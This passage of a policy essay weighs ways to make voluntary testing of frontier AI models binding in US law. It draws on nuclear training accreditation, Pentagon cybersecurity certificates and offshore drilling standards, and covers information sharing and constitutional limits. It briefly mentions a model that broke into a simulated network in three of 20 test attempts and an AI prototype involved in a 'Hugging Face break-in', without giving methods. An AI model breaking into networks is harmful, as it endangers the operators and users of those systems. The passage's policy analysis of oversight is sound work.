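INPO had the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors reported problems including staff asleep on the job. When the plant's managers responded poorly, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown, and several executives eventually lost their jobs.

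INPO also ran a voluntary scheme to accredit training at nuclear plants, which later became the basis of a binding rule. NRC's *Training and Qualification* gives the sequence:

1. In January 1983, Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or "other appropriate Commission guidance" on training within a year.
2. NRC staff proposed a rule in 1984. INPO's retiring president warned that it would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". The NRC instead published a policy statement in 1985 that endorsed INPO's scheme and bound nobody.
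3. Public Citizen, a consumer group, went to court. In 1990, a federal appeals court ruled that the statute called for requirements and that "nonmandatory suggestions" were not enough.
4. The NRC's commissioners rejected a first draft as too prescriptive. The final rule, in April 1993, required every plant to base its training on a systematic analysis of each job. The NRC had concluded that plants with properly run, accredited programmes would already comply.

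The industry therefore kept almost everything it had built, but it had to make its accreditation criteria public. The collapse that INPO's president predicted did not happen, probably because the rule gave plants a reason to stay accredited. But the rule took ten years, and Congress had wanted it within one.

The NRC's reliance on the industry later proved dangerous. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. The pressure was being held in only by a thin lining that was not designed to do so. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that the regulator had accepted the industry's position on cracking without independently checking key assumptions. That position came from groups of plant owners, not from INPO, but a regulator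 that relied on AI developers' own risk reports could make the same mistake.

A voluntary body also struggles to recruit newcomers. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. At least one more hoped to join, and others thought it was too early to decide. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because its chair considered the industry's safety culture strong.

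### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificates

Defence contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of weapon parts. From the end of 2017, the Defense Department required many of them to protect it by following NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements. Their contracts made NIST's guidance binding, but the department mostly relied on companies to judge their own compliance.

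Evidence that many contractors were not complying forced the change. In 2019, the department's inspector general reported that the contractors it examined had not consistently implemented the required protections. Later cases showed that self-assessments could be badly wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in 2021. An outside consultant then scored it at minus 142, where the lowest possible score is minus 203. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the Justice Department's allegations.

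The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which kept NIST's requirements but changed who checks them. Companies with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Many companies with more sensitive information need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years, and government staff assess the small group whose work is most sensitive.

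The main problems have been delays and an outdated standard. The department announced CMMC in 2019, published a version with five levels in 2020, cut it to three in 2021 after complaints about cost and complexity, and began writing it into contracts only in November 2025. At that point assessors were still using the old revision of SP 800-171, although NIST had issued a new one in May 2024. It is too early to know whether the certificates have reduced thefts of information.

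CMMC has an advantage over the software security mandate that the White House budget office withdrew, because the Pentagon put CMMC into regulations, which take longer to undo than a memorandum. But like any procurement rule, a similar scheme could not bind an AI developer willing to give up federal contracts.

### Five routes to a binding standard

Congress could build on voluntary evaluations in at least five ways, and could combine them. The table applies each to the model from the earlier example, which broke into a simulated network in three of 20 attempts.

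| Route | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Fund the evaluator and leave participation voluntary | Government staff test it if the developer agrees, and the developer can release it whatever they find |
| Require participation but leave methods to guidance | The developer must submit it, but the tester can change the test, and a bad result has no automatic effect |
| Grant a presumption of compliance | A developer that followed a recognised standard is presumed to have met its legal duty |
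| Cite a technical standard in regulation | The developer must run the cited test, and the model fails if the standard allows fewer than three break-ins |
| Require approval before release | The developer must wait for the regulator's decision |

Funding the evaluator would be quickest. It needs little new law and would preserve the cooperation that has led to quick repairs, but it would do nothing about a company that declined testing or ignored the results. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged their exposure to the housing market. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO voluntarily, which supporters can cite in favour of a voluntary approach, but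 those utilities share an insurer and need a federal licence to operate. AI developers have neither constraint, so they could leave much more easily.

**Compulsory participation** closes that gap and lets testers change their methods as models change. OpenAI's June plan would require it for the most capable models. The developer would have to publish the government's findings and its own response to them, but the government could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the developer could go ahead if testers missed their deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when testers were busiest. It suggests a limited extension instead. That seems a modest burden, although repeated extensions would in effect create a licensing system.

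Vague duties also encourage companies to comply only on paper. Bullock cites xAI, whose published safety framework satisfies California's law but describes the company's practices only in cursory terms. He proposes letting the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents by regulation. Congress would also have to specify which parts are binding, since the NRC lost in court after it issued guidance where the statute required it to set binding requirements.

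A *presumption of compliance* would reward companies that have already invested in good testing, while still allowing a better method. The nuclear training rule worked similarly. The most likely failure is a weak standard, which has a precedent in offshore drilling. The Interior Department used to adopt standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The regulator could guard against this by withdrawing recognition from a weak standard and by letting evidence of danger override the presumption. Three break-ins would then count against the developer even if it had followed every step.

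Citing a technical standard would give the most comparable results, and developers would know exactly what to do. But fixed tests become outdated, as CMMC shows, and a cited standard can omit something vital. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or for an important pressure test that checks whether a well is sealed, so an operator could have followed every rule and still drilled dangerously.

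An AI regulator could reduce both problems by writing only the slow-changing parts into the regulation and keeping a separate list of current test networks. But if that list determined whether a company had broken the law, changing it would probably require public notice, a chance to comment and a stated reason. Those steps take time, and the regulator would have to find a way to consult people about tests whose contents it wanted to keep secret.

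*Approval before release* is the only one of the five designed to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public while officials are still deciding. In June, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. But approval depends most heavily on a pass mark, and voluntary testing has not produced one that the government and developers agree on. Without one, officials would have to decide case by case, as they did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June. A backlog like OSHA's would last longer than several generations of models.

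Supporters of approval can fairly answer that companies already face improvised restrictions, and that a statute could add published criteria, a deadline and a right to appeal. Approval would also have to cover models for internal use, such as the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

Today's evaluations could support compulsory participation first, because it requires testers and access but no agreement on how much danger is acceptable. A presumption or a cited standard could follow for cyber tests, where the methods are most advanced. Approval could also begin with cyber tests, but extending it to loss of control would require judgments that evaluators cannot yet make reliably.

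### Would companies share less once sharing was compulsory?

Companies that share information freely may become guarded when the law requires them to share it. This argument was tested when campaigners used the Freedom of Information Act to request reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the nuclear regulator, the NRC. The reports drew on candid comments from staff at nuclear plants. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports.

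*The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (Department of Justice, 1993) explains the court's reasoning. Companies will probably stop giving the government information voluntarily if the government publishes it. Publication doesn't threaten the supply of information that the law requires, but the government still has to worry about whether that information is reliable.

Reliability is the bigger concern for AI. A statute that makes a developer hand over its logs can't make an engineer volunteer that something in them looks odd. Company lawyers might start checking every answer before it reached a tester, and companies might write fewer frank internal reports if they expected to have to disclose them.

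The loss would be smaller if the law required companies to hand over records but kept conversations confidential. The court also held that information counts as voluntarily submitted when an agency could have demanded it but did not. Congress could therefore let the testing centre compel evidence while still accepting material in confidence from companies that cooperated. In 2019 the Supreme Court adopted a broader test for confidential business information, so companies may now be able to protect private material even when a law requires them to submit it.

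Voluntary sharing also has limits. There were warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Confidentiality alone would not have been enough to bring them to an outside tester, but compulsory reporting of near misses might have been.

### Could the largest companies shape the rules?

Developers have much of the expertise a regulator would need, so excluding them would produce worse tests. Under OpenAI's plan, the government would write the methods for measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, but it would work with developers and use measurements they supplied. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that whoever defines such a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. A lenient benchmark could therefore weaken an otherwise strict statute.

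Gaps in a company's proposal can also be hard to notice until someone compares it with others. CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI, including state bills, European rules and a proposal from Anthropic. Only Anthropic's lacked measures to protect models from theft or unauthorised access. The omission may not have been self-interested, since Anthropic has its own reasons to prevent theft, but a legislature that copied the proposal would have left those protections out of its law.

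The Institute's remedy is for a public body to take advice from companies but keep final control of the text, publish the methods and have outsiders validate them. Cheaper access to testing would also matter, because if only the largest developers could afford the required evaluations, even a rule that treated everyone alike would protect them from new competitors.

### What would the Constitution limit?

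Congress cannot give private companies the power to make binding rules for their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for others. In 1940, it upheld a later coal law under which private boards proposed prices but a government commission made the decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court accepted a private administrator's role in a telephone subsidy programme because the federal agency remained in charge.

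A licensed AI verifier that tests a model and advises the government should therefore be fairly safe from legal challenge. It would be easier to challenge a verifier whose refusal blocked a release without government review, or a self-regulatory organisation whose rules bound every developer without an agency's approval.

This limit makes it harder to keep standards current. When an agency cites a dated edition of a standard, it has chosen that text itself. A law that automatically adopted a private committee's future revisions would stay up to date, but it would give the committee something close to legislative power. It is safer for the agency to approve each revision and to have enough staff to do so quickly.

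**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment restricts what the government can make companies say. Courts are usually more willing to let the government require plain facts about a product than opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

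If a company objects that the law forces it to speak, a requirement to publish a model's test score, number of runs and settings looks easier to defend than a requirement to publish an opinion on whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Having the company send the opinion confidentially to a regulator instead might weaken the objection, but the company could still raise it.

Developers could also challenge a requirement for approval before release by arguing that a model's answers are speech and that a licence is therefore a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI output. A regulator would have a stronger case for stopping a model because it can break into computer networks than because officials dislike the opinions in its answers.
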